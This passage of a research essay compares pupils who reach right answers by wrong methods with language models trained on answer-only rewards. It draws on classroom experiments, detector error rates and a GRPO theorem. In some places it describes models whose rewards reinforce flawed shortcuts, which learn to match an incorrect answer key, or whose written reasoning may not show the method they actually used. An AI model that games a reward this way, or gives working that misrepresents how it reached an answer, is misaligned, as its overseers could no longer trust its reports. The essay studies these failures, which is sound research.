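false alarms per detection = (f × number sound) / (d × number flawed)

Right answers reached by sound methods outnumber those reached by flawed methods by about 37 to 1, so a model that wrongly flags even a small share of the sound ones produces many false alarms. If it finds 84 percent of the flawed cases, it can wrongly flag only about 2 percent of the sound ones before false alarms outnumber correct detections.

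*The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a second paper on the same data, reports enough results to compare three models on one test set. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Model | Flawed cases found, of 61 | Sound cases flagged, of 2,221 | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (fine-tuned classifier) | 35 | about 16 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | about 198 | 4.6 |
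| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | about 400 | 7.8 |

About two out of three of BERT's flags were correct, which would be quite useful to a teacher. This result doesn't support the paper's claim that a simple yes-or-no detector is not viable "at any foreseeable accuracy". But BERT missed 26 of the 61 cases, so a school has to choose between missing many misconceptions and questioning many pupils who understand. The better choice depends on what happens after a flag. A wrong flag does little harm if it only leads to another question, but more if a teacher has to investigate each one.

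The first paper reports a lower figure for Gemini with a different prompt, 4.3 false alarms per detection. That calculation also applies the model's error rate to wrong answers, which don't need this screening because the answer key already catches them. For right answers alone, the same rates give fewer than three false alarms per detection. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, found as many flawed cases as Gemini but accepted only 55 percent of the sound explanations, which makes its detection rate nearly useless.

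Giving Gemma a mark scheme that described the expected method reduced the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged from 25 percent to 18 percent, without changing how many flawed ones it found. The researchers also let the models reply that an explanation was too brief to judge. Gemma did so for seven of the 61 flawed cases, and for most of these the human raters hadn't been able to name a specific misconception either. A better model might not help with those cases, because the pupils may not have written enough.

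### Choosing numbers that expose known bugs

Imran and Bulathwela advise test writers to check each question against known errors, and to change the numbers if any of those errors would still give the right answer. A computer can do this checking if the errors are written as programs. Chen and colleagues built the check into their library, which chooses numbers so that the wrong rule always gives a wrong answer. For borrowing errors, it builds the numbers digit by digit to force a borrow in the intended column.

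The rule would replace four of the six subtractions above and keep 365 - 109 and 733 - 216, which expose both bugs. If a teacher wants some easier problems for other reasons, the test should still have enough problems that expose each known bug to bring a pupil with that bug below the pass mark, since a pupil can get one of them wrong and still pass. It also helps if different bugs give different wrong answers, as they do on the last two subtractions, because the marker can then see which bug to correct.

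This check works only for bugs that someone has already described. The diagnostic programs failed with about half of children, which suggests that many errors don't come from a single known bug. For doubtful explanations, Imran and Bulathwela propose a follow-up question, such as a transfer test. They had a model write such questions for seven of the flawed responses, but haven't yet collected pupils' answers to them.

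## Classroom experiments on practice and marking

Many children in the United States think that the equals sign means "add up the numbers". To fill the blank in 3 + 4 = _ + 5, they add everything and write 12, when the answer is 2. But the same rule correctly gives 7 for 3 + 4 = _, and it works for every addition that ends in a blank. Unlike Benny's rule for adding decimals, it can therefore earn a pupil full marks on ordinary sums for years. This makes the equals sign a good place to test whether success on narrow practice makes wrong methods harder to change.

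The rule is very common. *Organization matters* (Chesney, McNeil and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier finding that nearly 80 percent of US children aged 7 to 11 get equations with operations on both sides wrong. The psychologist Nicole McNeil argues, in the University of Notre Dame's *A mathematical problem that just doesn’t add up*, that the errors come partly from what these children already know. Between the ages of 7 and 9, they notice that the equals sign and the blank come together at the end of a problem, and they learn to expect it. Another explanation is that they lack something they will later acquire, such as fluency with basic arithmetic.

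The two explanations lead to different predictions about practice. If children lack fluency, more sums should help them with equations, but if they have learned the wrong lesson from sums, more of the same kind should not help and might do harm.

### Changing the layout of the sums

In the most direct test with children, McNeil, Fyfe and colleagues (2011) changed only how the sums looked. They randomly assigned children to practise addition in the usual layout (2 + 2 = 4) or in reverse (4 = 2 + 2), as reported in *Benefits of Practicing 4 = 2 + 2*. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, found that the trial met its standards without reservations. The comparison it reviewed included 60 pupils in grades 1 to 3.

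Children who practised reversed sums scored an average of 1.43 at solving equations, against 0.33 for those who practised the usual ones. They were also better at defining the equals sign, averaging 0.23 against 0.03. Both groups practised addition, so a difference in fluency is unlikely to explain the results.

Marks are also unlikely to explain the difference. Adding all the numbers gives the right answer to both _ = 2 + 2 and 2 + 2 = _, so a teacher who marked only answers would have given the wrong rule full credit in both groups. Moving the blank was enough to change how well children did on equations, so practice can evidently weaken a wrong rule even when the rule gives the right answer to every problem.

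This result is relevant to whether practice makes a wrong rule more common. It shows that the layout of the sums matters, but we can't tell from comparing these two groups whether the usual sums strengthened the rule or the reversed ones weakened it.

The trial also provides evidence on resistance to correction, because the children went on to solve equations with feedback. The reversed group then averaged 2.33 and the usual group 1.30. If the two tests used the same scale, the reversed group improved by 0.90 and the usual group by 0.97. Children who had practised the usual sums were still well behind, but they seem to have gained about as much from the feedback as the others, so their lower scores don't show that they were harder to correct.

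An older study gives more support to the idea of resistance. According to *Noticing relevant problem features*, McNeil and Martha Alibali found in 2005 that children who held the arithmetic patterns most firmly were less likely to learn from later lessons on equations. But the researchers did not assign children to hold the patterns firmly, so those who did may also have differed from their classmates in other ways.

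*An Examination of Third- and Fourth-Graders' Equivalence Knowledge After Classroom Instruction* compares pupils who could already solve the equations, pupils who learned to during the lessons, and pupils who never did. Those who never learned still defined the equals sign as an instruction to calculate. They also had a relatively weak grasp of equal amounts in tasks without symbols, so their difficulty may have come from a missing idea as well as a wrong one. Those who learned during the lessons kept what they had learned, and they understood the equals sign about as well as the pupils who could already solve the equations. For them, years of success with ordinary sums had not made the habit of reading the equals sign as an instruction to calculate especially hard to change.

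A lesson can also remind children of the rule it is meant to correct. Chesney and McNeil (2014), in *Activation of Operational Thinking During Arithmetic Practice Hinders Learning And Transfer*, cite work by McNeil showing that children learn less from a lesson on the equals sign when the sign appears in an ordinary sum, such as 15 + 13 = 28. This is a kind of resistance, but it depends on the teacher's example, and a different one might avoid it.

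### An old rule in educated adults

If a wrong rule can survive years of lessons that contradict it, traces of it should remain in adults. McNeil, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Continuity in Representation Between Children and Adults*, looked for these traces in 184 undergraduates who had gone to elementary school in the United States. In most conditions, the students began with 96 short problems of one kind. All the students then saw three equations, such as 6 + 8 + 4 = 7 + _, for at most 1.5 seconds each. A student who wrongly adds all the numbers in this equation gets 25 instead of 11.

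| What students did first | Solved at least one equation | Equations answered by adding everything, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition facts, such as 8 + 4 | 21 of 86 (24%) | 1.94 |
| Mixing colours, such as yellow and blue | 31 of 68 (46%) | 1.66 |
| Nothing | 6 of 11 (55%) | 1.36 |
| Simple algebra, such as 8 = 4 + x | 16 of 19 (84%) | 0.68 |

Students did worse on the equations after practising addition facts, even though this practice used the skill that the equations needed. This is evidence against the view that people lack only fluency. The algebra group saw the same numbers and did far better, so neither the numbers nor tiredness can explain the result.

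McNeil and colleagues estimate that practising addition cut the odds of solving an equation by a factor of more than five. That estimate gives equal weight to the three comparison groups, including the algebra group, whose practice helped. The effect is still large when compared with colour mixing alone, where the counts in the table give a factor of about 2.6. Use of the childhood rule of adding all the numbers rose less, from 1.66 equations to 1.94. Students who had only mixed colours already used this rule on more than half of the equations, so time pressure probably caused most of its use.

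To check whether the procedure would trick anybody, the researchers compared 22 students who had attended elementary school in Asia, mostly in Korea, Singapore, China and Hong Kong, with 22 similar students schooled in the United States. Among the 13 students in each group who had practised addition, about 70 percent of those schooled in Asia solved at least one equation, compared with 8 percent of those schooled in the United States. This makes a simple trick less likely, but the groups were small and the school systems differ in many ways, so the result can't establish that early sums were the cause.

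The students might also have got into a habit of adding during the experiment. Abraham Luchins showed with water-jar puzzles in the 1940s that people who solve several problems by one method tend to keep using it after it stops working. McNeil and colleagues reply that the students schooled in Asia should then have picked up the habit too. They also point to a fourth experiment, in which 74 students had unlimited time to solve six algebra word problems. Those who had practised arithmetic solved 2.43 on average, and the others solved 3.14. But the researchers counted only correct answers, so this result doesn't show that students had gone back to adding everything.

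These experiments are good evidence that the old rule persists. Students at or above the 90th percentile in mathematics showed the same pattern, so even people who had learned algebra well had kept the old rule alongside the new one. The experiments don't show that marks preserved it, because the students wrote down their sums in the laboratory without hearing whether they were right, and nobody recorded how their schoolteachers had marked their work. McNeil and colleagues also expect the effect of the practice to last for minutes, not hours, in students like these.

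Ordinary notation may do adults no harm. Chesney and McNeil had 62 students at a selective university learn unfamiliar multiplication tables, such as the 17-times table, over two weeks. One group saw the usual equals sign, another saw phrases like "is equivalent to", and a third saw phrases like "multiplies to". After each attempt, the computer showed the completed equation. The "multiplies to" group gained less speed from practice. They answered practised facts 1.9 seconds faster than unpractised ones, compared with 3.5 seconds faster for the other two groups combined. On division problems built from the same facts, the difference was 1.7 seconds, compared with 3.5.

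The students who saw the plain equals sign did as well as those who saw "is equivalent to". So practice in the standard format did not harm people who already read the sign correctly. Only wording that suggested a one-way calculation made them slower and less flexible. Even then, they got about 94 percent of the multiplications right, and no flawed method spread.

The title of Kim and Pak's 2002 study of physics students in Korea gives the result: *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*. This could happen because a student who believes that a moving object needs a constant push to keep going can still divide a force by a mass and get the right acceleration. A thousand problems of that kind would give the student no reason to doubt the belief.

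The students' misconceptions persisted here too, which is striking after so much practice. But nobody assigned students to solve a thousand problems or a hundred, so the study can't show that practice strengthened the misconceptions. They might have persisted just as well without it. The result does refute the idea that enough correct answers will eventually produce understanding by themselves.

### Telling children only whether they are right

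These studies changed or measured practice but did not show what marking does. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, come much closer to testing an answer-only reward. They worked with 108 second- and third-graders who could not solve any equations with operations on both sides. They taught about half of them a correct method: add up one side, then count up from the number on the other side until the two match. The rest spent the time comparing sums.

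Each child then tried 12 problems and described after each one how they had solved it. Half the children heard whether each answer was right or wrong. This feedback depended only on the number, not the method. The researchers left out nine untaught children who had worked out a correct method before the practice began, but this didn't change the pattern of results.

| Group | Correct method during practice | Score on later test |
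|---|---|---|
| Untaught, unmarked | 9% | 18% |
| Untaught, marked | 30% | 50% |
| Taught, unmarked | 90% | 81% |
| Taught, marked | 77% | 62% |

Marking answers only as "right" or "wrong" helped the untaught children a lot. Nine of the 22 who got no marking used the same wrong method on all nine equations with operations on both sides, while none of the children whose answers were marked did. The gain also held on test problems that differed from the practice ones, for example by including subtraction, so the children had learned more than a trick for one kind of equation.

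Answer-only marking could do this because the children's wrong rule, adding all the numbers, always gives too large an answer for such an equation. The rule was never marked right, so the children had to look for another method, and many found a sound one without any teaching. On ordinary sums, adding all the numbers gives the right answer, so the same children would have been marked right every time.

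The test also included questions about what the equals sign means and whether statements such as 7 = 3 + 4 are true, and marking made no detectable difference to children's answers to these. Marking therefore got children to replace a wrong method with a right one, perhaps without improving their understanding of why the new one worked.

Surprisingly, marking lowered the taught children's test score from 81 to 62 percent. In a second experiment, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson taught the method to all the children and told some of them whether each answer was right and what the correct answer was, either after each problem or at the end. Both kinds of feedback reduced the odds of a perfect test score, to about a third of the odds without feedback when it was immediate and about an eighth when it came at the end. Average scores differed less, at 83 percent without feedback, 78 percent with immediate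 feedback and 71 percent with feedback at the end. Scores on the questions about meaning were 53 percent without feedback and about 40 percent in both feedback groups.

It isn't clear why. One obvious possibility is that answer-only marking penalised children who used the right method but made a slip in the adding. But this happened on only 6 percent of attempts in the first experiment, and the results stayed the same without the children who had experienced it more than once.

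Children whose answers were marked also tried more kinds of wrong method, so the marking may have made them less sure of a method they had only just learned. This can't fully explain the result, because feedback at the end also lowered scores, and it came too late to change what children did during practice. The researchers suggest that feedback may have distracted children with things they already knew, or made them less confident. The children's ratings of difficulty and of themselves support neither suggestion.

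In the first experiment, plain marking made a wrong rule less likely to persist. The harm to taught children was real, but reward entrenching a flawed method doesn't explain it, because the wrong methods they tried were hardly ever marked "right". We don't know how long either effect lasts, because the children took the test a few minutes after practising. In an earlier study by the same team, though, the harm was still there two weeks later.

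The effect of feedback also varies in broader reviews. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which feedback improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Two older meta-analyses found mostly positive effects, but in a third of cases feedback made no difference or did harm. Most of this research tested adults on recall, for instance of lists they had learned, where errors don't come from using a wrong method. The averages are therefore little help in predicting what happens to a pupil whose wrong method gives right answers.

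### Marks for methods and reasons

School examiners often give an answer mark for the right result and a method mark for valid working. The method mark is the classroom counterpart of a process reward. Imran and Bulathwela based their marking scheme on the distinction between the two marks. Their scheme also allows an explanation to be marked as too brief to judge, which protects pupils who understand but write little.

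When Imran and Bulathwela had a language model do the marking, small changes in the wording of its instructions changed its accuracy by about one percentage point, while a complete redesign of the marking scheme lowered it by 27 points. A classroom comparison of method marks and answer marks would therefore need a carefully specified scheme, because two schemes meant to reward good reasoning could reward quite different things.

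The researchers also write that automated feedback based on answers alone "will reinforce" misconceptions. The worry is reasonable, but their study doesn't test it, because they did not follow pupils to see whether a misconception grew stronger after an answer was marked right.

Method marks would not always help, either. Suppose a pupil answers 3 + 4 = _ with 7 and writes "I added 3 and 4". The working is valid, so it earns the method mark, even if the pupil thinks the equals sign means "add everything". The working doesn't show this mistake, but a different equation could, so changing the problem to 3 + 4 = _ + 5 would help more than marking the working more strictly.

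In a two-tier test, pupils give an answer and then the reason for it, as they did in the Eedi questions. In a question about the equals sign, pupils could explain why 7 goes in the blank, and "because the two sides have to be the same" would be much better evidence of understanding than "because you add them". Asking for reasons can help a test detect wrong ideas, but it would take a further experiment to find out whether pupils who regularly have to give reasons abandon wrong ideas sooner than pupils who give only answers.

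Asking children to describe their steps is not enough by itself to make them give up a wrong method. In Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's experiments, every child had to say how they had solved each problem, yet 41 percent of those who got neither teaching nor marking used one wrong method throughout. A child can accurately describe a wrong method, as in "I just added them all up", without coming to doubt it. A prompt to explain why the method works might help more, but these experiments didn't include one.

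A teacher's explanations do seem to matter. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) taught some children the idea behind equations of this kind and others a procedure for solving them. Children who learned the idea worked out a correct procedure themselves and used it on new problems. Those who learned the procedure adopted it but could apply it to new problems only to a limited extent. This supports explaining the concept, but the study compared two kinds of lesson, and feedback that explains a pupil's own mistake might work differently.

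Telling pupils the correct answer, as well as whether theirs was right, seems to make less difference than one might expect. In earlier work with these equations, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's team found similar effects whether or not the feedback included the correct answer, though reviews across many subjects have often found that including it helps. Neither comparison covers pupils who are already right, because they have already written the correct answer.

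Pupils who get right answers by a wrong method matter most for the case against answer-only rewards, but experiments so far have mostly missed them. Experiments that vary the practice problems, such as those with addition facts, usually keep the marking the same or leave it out. Those that vary the marking, such as Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's, usually use problems on which the common wrong methods give wrong answers. The missing experiment would give a page of ordinary sums to children who add all the numbers in any problem, mark the work of only half the children, and then teach them all the same lesson on equations.

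## How far pupils and trained models are comparable

Researchers can run something close to this missing experiment on language models, because they can copy a model and train the copies under different rewards. The results would apply to pupils only if rewards affect a pupil's methods in roughly the way they affect a model's. This requires at least that both pupils and models have more than one method for a problem and become more likely to use a method after it succeeds.

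Children seem to learn partly by favouring methods that have worked before. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes computer simulations of how children choose between ways of doing arithmetic. The simulations record how fast and accurate each strategy has been, and the simulated child favours those with good records.

A later version of the simulation could also invent strategies. Before the simulated child tries a new way of adding, a filter rejects it if it breaks a basic requirement, such as including both numbers in the total. The filter was included because preschoolers in an earlier study had discovered several valid ways to add over 30 sessions of practice, but no invalid ones. An answer-only reward acts only on complete attempts, so it can't reject a method before the model tries it, although the model's existing knowledge may make absurd methods unlikely.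 A child's filter depends on how well the child understands the topic, and Benny's let through a rule for adding fractions that made 2/1 + 1/2 equal 1.

### How a mark changes a method

A pupil gets one mark for one attempt and can think about what the mark means. They might trace a wrong answer to one step and change only that step. Benny instead decided that the answer key gave his answer in another form, and kept his rule.

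GRPO gives a whole rollout the same credit, so it can't credit one step differently from another. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that credit is uniform in this way when rewards depend only on the output. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, describes uniform credit as the limitation that most of the methods it covers, including process rewards, try to improve on.

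Comparing many attempts partly makes up for this. Suppose a model writes the same pointless opening sentence in half of its successes and half of its failures. The positive and negative advantages roughly cancel, so the sentence stays about as common as before. But a wrong rule that succeeds more often than the model's other methods will become more common. GRPO can therefore reinforce a flawed method that happens to produce right answers across a set of problems, whereas a pupil can go wrong by misreading a single mark.

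Pupils and models also differ in what they can learn from failure. In Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's experiment, being marked wrong led many of the untaught children to find a correct method. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when its rollouts all fail or all succeed, so it must sometimes reach the right answer before the reward can help.

### Practice and prior knowledge

Models get far more practice than pupils. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Judging from other figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model tried roughly 208,000 problems about 26 times each. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, studied pupils using MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program. The average pupil had between 25 and 91 recorded attempts on each topic,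 each a first attempt at one step of a problem.

Pupils learn much more from each attempt than trained models do. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), the study that Simpson and colleagues were replicating, covered 27 datasets from online practice. Students typically began at about 65 percent correct and gained about 2.5 percentage points, or 0.1 in log odds, with each opportunity to practise a skill. At that rate, a typical student would reach 80 percent, the lower of the pass marks in Benny's course, after about eight opportunities. But the programs also taught students about their errors, so the gains did not come from right-or-wrong marks alone.

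If a pupil can learn a skill from eight or ten problems, a single worksheet on which a wrong rule also gives the right answers might be enough to establish that rule. A few such problems would matter much less among the 208,000 in DeepSeek's training, unless the same wrong rule gave the right answer to thousands of them.

Still, models can also improve after very narrow practice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem each. One copy's score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as a copy trained on 1,209 problems. The children who practised only ordinary sums showed no comparable improvement.

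Prior knowledge explains much of the difference. Another copy of the model also improved a lot after training on a single problem about the force of wind on a sail. Before this training, the model could usually do every key step of that problem except the cube root at the end. Wang and colleagues also raised the test score by 27 points with no outcome reward, using only a term that encourages varied outputs. Part of the gain in some of their runs came from putting answers in the expected format. So the reward seems mainly to have led the model to use methods it already had. In line with this, nearly every problem they tried as the only training example helped a lot, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward.

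The answer key for the sail problem was also slightly wrong, giving a wind speed of 12.8 miles per hour when the answer is about 12.7. Before training, 58 percent of the model's attempts ended in 12.7 and 6 percent in 12.8. The reward went to answers that matched the key, so it favoured a less accurate cube root in the last step, and within 100 training steps the model was earning it almost every time. Scores on other problems still rose, so rewarding one wrong answer evidently did no general harm here, though the average could have risen even if the model got worse at cube roots.

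### Whether the working shows the method

People can misreport how they solved a problem. In an experiment that Siegler describes, German second-graders solved problems such as 18 + 5 - 5 in weekly sessions. A child who notices that the fives cancel can answer 18 without calculating. Almost 90 percent of the children used this shortcut before they could report it. They said they had added and subtracted, but they answered within four seconds, which was too fast for that. When a child first used the shortcut in this way, solution times fell from an average of 12 seconds to under three. The shortcut is valid, but a child could presumably misreport an invalid one too.

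These children's speed revealed how they were working. With a model, researchers can interrupt the reasoning instead. Yu and colleagues did this and found that some answers were in effect fixed before the model began to write. After Wang and colleagues' model had attempted the sail problem more than a million times, its reasoning on that problem became long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its reasoning on test problems was still readable, so judging its methods from the training problem would have given a wrong idea of how it wrote elsewhere.

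The Eedi pupils chose an answer and then explained it, whereas a model usually writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can affect the answer. A model's working may therefore be better evidence of its method. But training also changes that working directly, and marking the Eedi pupils' answers would not have changed their explanations in this way.

### Why the two error rates measure different things

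Raters found flawed reasoning behind a correct answer in 343 of 20,964 pupil responses, or 1.6 percent. For models, Ding and colleagues report that 20 to 40 percent of correct rollouts are flawed positives. These figures do not show that models reason more than ten times as badly as pupils.

The pupil figure is a share of all answers, including wrong ones. As a share of right answers only, it is about 2.7 percent. The gap is still large, but the two studies used different criteria. The raters of pupils' work looked for an evident misconception, while a rollout counts as flawed if any step is logically invalid. Ding and colleagues count guessed answers and leaps in the reasoning as flaws. A pupil who writes "I just knew it" has shown no misconception, and some researchers keep such cases separate. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*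 (2026) uses a set of 36,695 pupil responses whose labels include "Neither" for vague or irrelevant thinking.

Length alone could account for much of the gap. The pupils' short explanations often had room for only one step. Suppose that each step in a correct solution has a 2.7 percent chance of being invalid, independently of the others. The chance of at least one invalid step in a solution of n steps is then:

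1 - (1 - 0.027)ⁿ

This gives 2.7 percent for one step and about 24 percent for ten. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that a pupil and a model could have the same error rate at each step and still have figures this different.

Human experts rated the pupils, whereas Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, to rate the trained models. Many of the other models they tested as judges flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. In a fair comparison, pupils and models would solve the same problems and show equally detailed working, and the same judges would apply one definition of a wrong method.

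### Training models on pupils' errors

Models can also learn pupils' errors directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small open models to make these errors by imitating worked solutions. No verifier scored or rewarded the models' own attempts, so the study doesn't test whether rewards entrench a flawed method, but it does show how a wrong rule spreads once a model has learned it.

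Liu and colleagues wrote a program that solves 16 types of linear equation step by step and can replace a correct step with one of 20 pupil errors from published catalogues. One such error is to multiply only the second term in the bracket by 3, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 2x + 15. The program generated the solutions, so they are not pupils' own work.

Each model first learned from 2,000 correct examples of each type, until it solved at least 90 percent of equations. It then trained on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single error. About 400 were enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the error in 3(2x + 5) on 90 percent of the equations where it could occur. Some errors took far fewer than the 2,000 examples used for correct solving, and others took more.

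| Training examples | Reproducing the error | Solving correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One error, with steps | Above 90% for many errors, given enough examples | Fell sharply, even where the error could not occur |
| One error plus correct solutions | 90–95% | Largely recovered where the error could not occur |
| Ten errors, 100–800 examples of each | Rose steadily | Rose from 93% to 98% |
| Wrong answers without steps | Below 30% | Fell when the models trained on ten errors |

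The researchers wanted to simulate a pupil who had one bug but could still do everything else. The models differed from this mainly in that they solved fewer problems correctly than before, because they applied the wrong rule too widely. Adding one correct example for every four wrong ones was often enough to prevent this, and accuracy recovered quickly with 200 to 400 correct examples. But the models still made the error where it applied. The correct examples limited the wrong rule without removing it, so their effect differed from that of problems that expose a pupil's bug.

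Training on ten errors at once did not make the models worse at solving problems correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell right reasoning from wrong. The models needed many examples of each error, though, and with 80 of each they had learned only one of the ten to the 90 percent standard.

Pupils often acquire bugs differently from trained models. On VanLehn's account, some of his pupils made up the rule of borrowing from the leftmost column when they met a problem that their lessons hadn't covered, rather than learning it from 400 worked examples.

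Under an answer-only reward, a model writes its own working, so a correct answer can reinforce an invalid step. The experiment in the last row of the table does not rule this out, because its models copied wrong answers without any working.

MISTAKE, a method from Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, simulates errors without a catalogue. It has a model suggest a wrong answer to a question. For the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and -10, which is 27, the model might suggest 17. The method then infers a misconception that would explain the answer, such as "the range is the largest number", and has a model simulate a pupil who believes it. If the simulated pupil also answers 17, the example gets extra weight in training. The match makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that any real pupil thinks this way. The best version of the method also discards cases in which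 the simulated pupil gets the right answer. That makes sense for simulating wrong answers, but it removes the cases in which a misconception would earn a reward.

### Three predictions for models

Since the rates aren't comparable, the pupil research is more useful for predicting patterns. It suggests that flawed positives will be concentrated on particular problems, as pupils' flawed reasoning was on two of the Eedi questions. Researchers would need to control for length and difficulty, because long problems offer more chances for an invalid step and hard ones may lead to guessing. The prediction would fail if flawed positives were spread evenly after those controls. It would be best supported if the same wrong method recurred on the same problems.

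Changing those problems should also remove the flawed positives, which is the aim of the new numbers that Imran and Bulathwela recommend. For models, counting flawed positives on the changed problems would be too easy a test, because a wrong method that now gives wrong answers produces no flawed positives, even if the model uses it as often as before. A better test would train a model on the changed problems and then check whether it still uses the wrong method on the original ones.

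The third prediction, that rewarded habits outlast the reward, has the weakest support in the evidence from pupils. Adults still add up all the numbers in an equation years after learning algebra, but nobody knows how much their early marks contributed. In the experiment with problems like 18 + 5 - 5, children who practised only this kind were more likely to use the shortcut on problems where it fails. Yet a week after discovering it, fewer than 35 percent used it on each of the first four problems, though most later found it again. A model's habits don't fade in a week without training, so finding one intact after training ends would be little evidence for the prediction. Researchers would have to switch the training to a check that the flawed method fails and measure how long the model takes to stop using it. The prediction would be wrong if a second model that had used the method just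 as often, but had never been rewarded for it, took equally long.

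## When theory predicts that flawed methods are reinforced

Training on answers alone should make a flawed method more common if it earns more reward than the other methods the model tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They divide a model's rollouts on a problem into those with sound reasoning and those with flawed reasoning, and use three numbers:

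- p is the share of rollouts with sound reasoning.
- α is the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer.
- β is the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right answer.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is pα + (1 - p)β. Sound rollouts earn α on average, so they differ from the overall average by

α - [pα + (1 - p)β] = (1 - p)(α - β)

Flawed rollouts earn β on average, so they differ from it by

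β - [pα + (1 - p)β] = -p(α - β)

When α is greater than β, sound rollouts have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones have a negative advantage. The model then learns to reason soundly more often, even though the reward depends only on the answer. When β is greater than α, the signs reverse. In both columns of this table, 30 percent of rollouts are sound, and 90 percent of those reach the right answer.

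| | Flawed reasoning is right half the time (β = 0.5) | Flawed reasoning is always right (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Sound rollouts, compared with the average | +0.28 | -0.07 |
| Flawed rollouts, compared with the average | -0.12 | +0.03 |
| Average advantage of sound rollouts in GRPO | +0.58 | -0.41 |
| Average advantage of flawed rollouts in GRPO | -0.25 | +0.18 |

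The last two rows divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.49 in the left column and 0.17 in the right. The difference in reward between sound and flawed rollouts is only a quarter as large on the right as on the left, but the difference in advantage is about 70 percent as large. GRPO can therefore reinforce a flawed method quite strongly even when it is only slightly more reliable than a sound one.

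Wen and colleagues rule out the right-hand column by assuming that α is greater than β, because they believe a model has learned enough knowledge and logic before this training begins. They accept that the assumption can fail, and suspect that its failure is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. That is a weak example, because switching languages isn't an invalid step.

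Whether the assumption holds also depends on what counts as sound. Wen and colleagues require correct reasoning to be accurate and to lead to the right answer. By that definition, α is close to 1, so flawed reasoning can be right only slightly more often than sound reasoning, if at all. But the definition also counts an attempt as flawed if it uses the right method and makes an arithmetic error, which Brown and VanLehn would call a slip and not a bug. To find out which methods spread, we should count such an attempt as sound. A sound method with ten steps, each done correctly 99 percent of the time, then gives the right answer only about 90 percent of the time, and a short wrong rule could be right more often.

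### A rule that works on some problems

The pupil's rule for (-a) - (-b) is to take the gap between a and b and attach a minus sign, which works when a is at least as large as b. If this is true of a fraction f of the training problems, a model that uses one method on every problem receives an average reward of α with the sound method and f with the rule. The rule therefore has the higher average reward only if f is greater than α. If α is 0.9, the sound method does better when the rule works on 70 percent of the training problems, and the rule does better when it works on 95 percent.

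GRPO lowers this threshold, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards on each problem separately. Call the standard deviation σ₁ on problems where the rule works and σ₂ on problems where it fails. The rule wins if

f(1 - α)/σ₁ > (1 - f)α/σ₂

Where the rule works, nearly every attempt succeeds, so σ₁ is small and dividing by it magnifies the rule's narrow lead. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.9, σ₁ is 0.17 and σ₂ is 0.44. In very large groups, training then favours the rule once it works on about 78 percent of the problems. The threshold is about 85 percent in groups of 16, and it is 90 percent again in variants of GRPO that leave out the division.

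A model might instead learn to choose its method by the type of problem. Where the rule works, β is 1, so training favours the rule even if such problems are rare in the training set, though the model then learns more slowly. Where the rule fails, β is 0, so training favours the sound method. If half the problems are of each type, a model that switches methods this way scores 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for one that always uses the sound method.

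A model that switched at the right point would make no systematic errors, and only its stated reason, that the negatives make the result negative, would be wrong. But the model might instead learn to switch based on another feature that coincides with a being larger than b in training. For example, if a had two digits in every training problem where it was larger and one digit in the others, the model might use the rule whenever a has two digits. It would then answer -3 to (-12) - (-15), when the correct answer is 3. A transfer test for this model needs problems in which a has two digits but b is larger.

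### Several flawed methods at once

The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one method with one success rate, which can obscure a flawed method that often gives the right answer. For example, a model might sometimes guess and sometimes use a wrong shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer.

| Method | Success rate | Share early in training | Compared with average reward | Share later | Compared with average reward |
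|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 30% | +0.34 | 60% | -0.02 |
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 20% | +0.39 | 40% | +0.03 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 50% | -0.36 | 0% | – |

Early on, flawed reasoning as a whole succeeds only 41 percent of the time (β = 0.41), so the theorem correctly predicts that sound reasoning will become more common. But the shortcut becomes more common too, because both are replacing guesses. Once the guesses have gone, β is 0.95 and sound reasoning starts to become less common. β rises here because the reward removes the least successful flawed methods first, whereas Wen and colleagues expect it to fall during training as the model abandons spurious patterns. A researcher who stopped measuring early would see both accuracy and sound reasoning improve and might not notice the shortcut.

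A flawed step can also spread without helping the model reach the answer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which George R. Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the covariance between having the trait and reproductive success. With sound reasoning as the trait and reward in place of reproductive success, the covariance is p(1 - p)(α - β).

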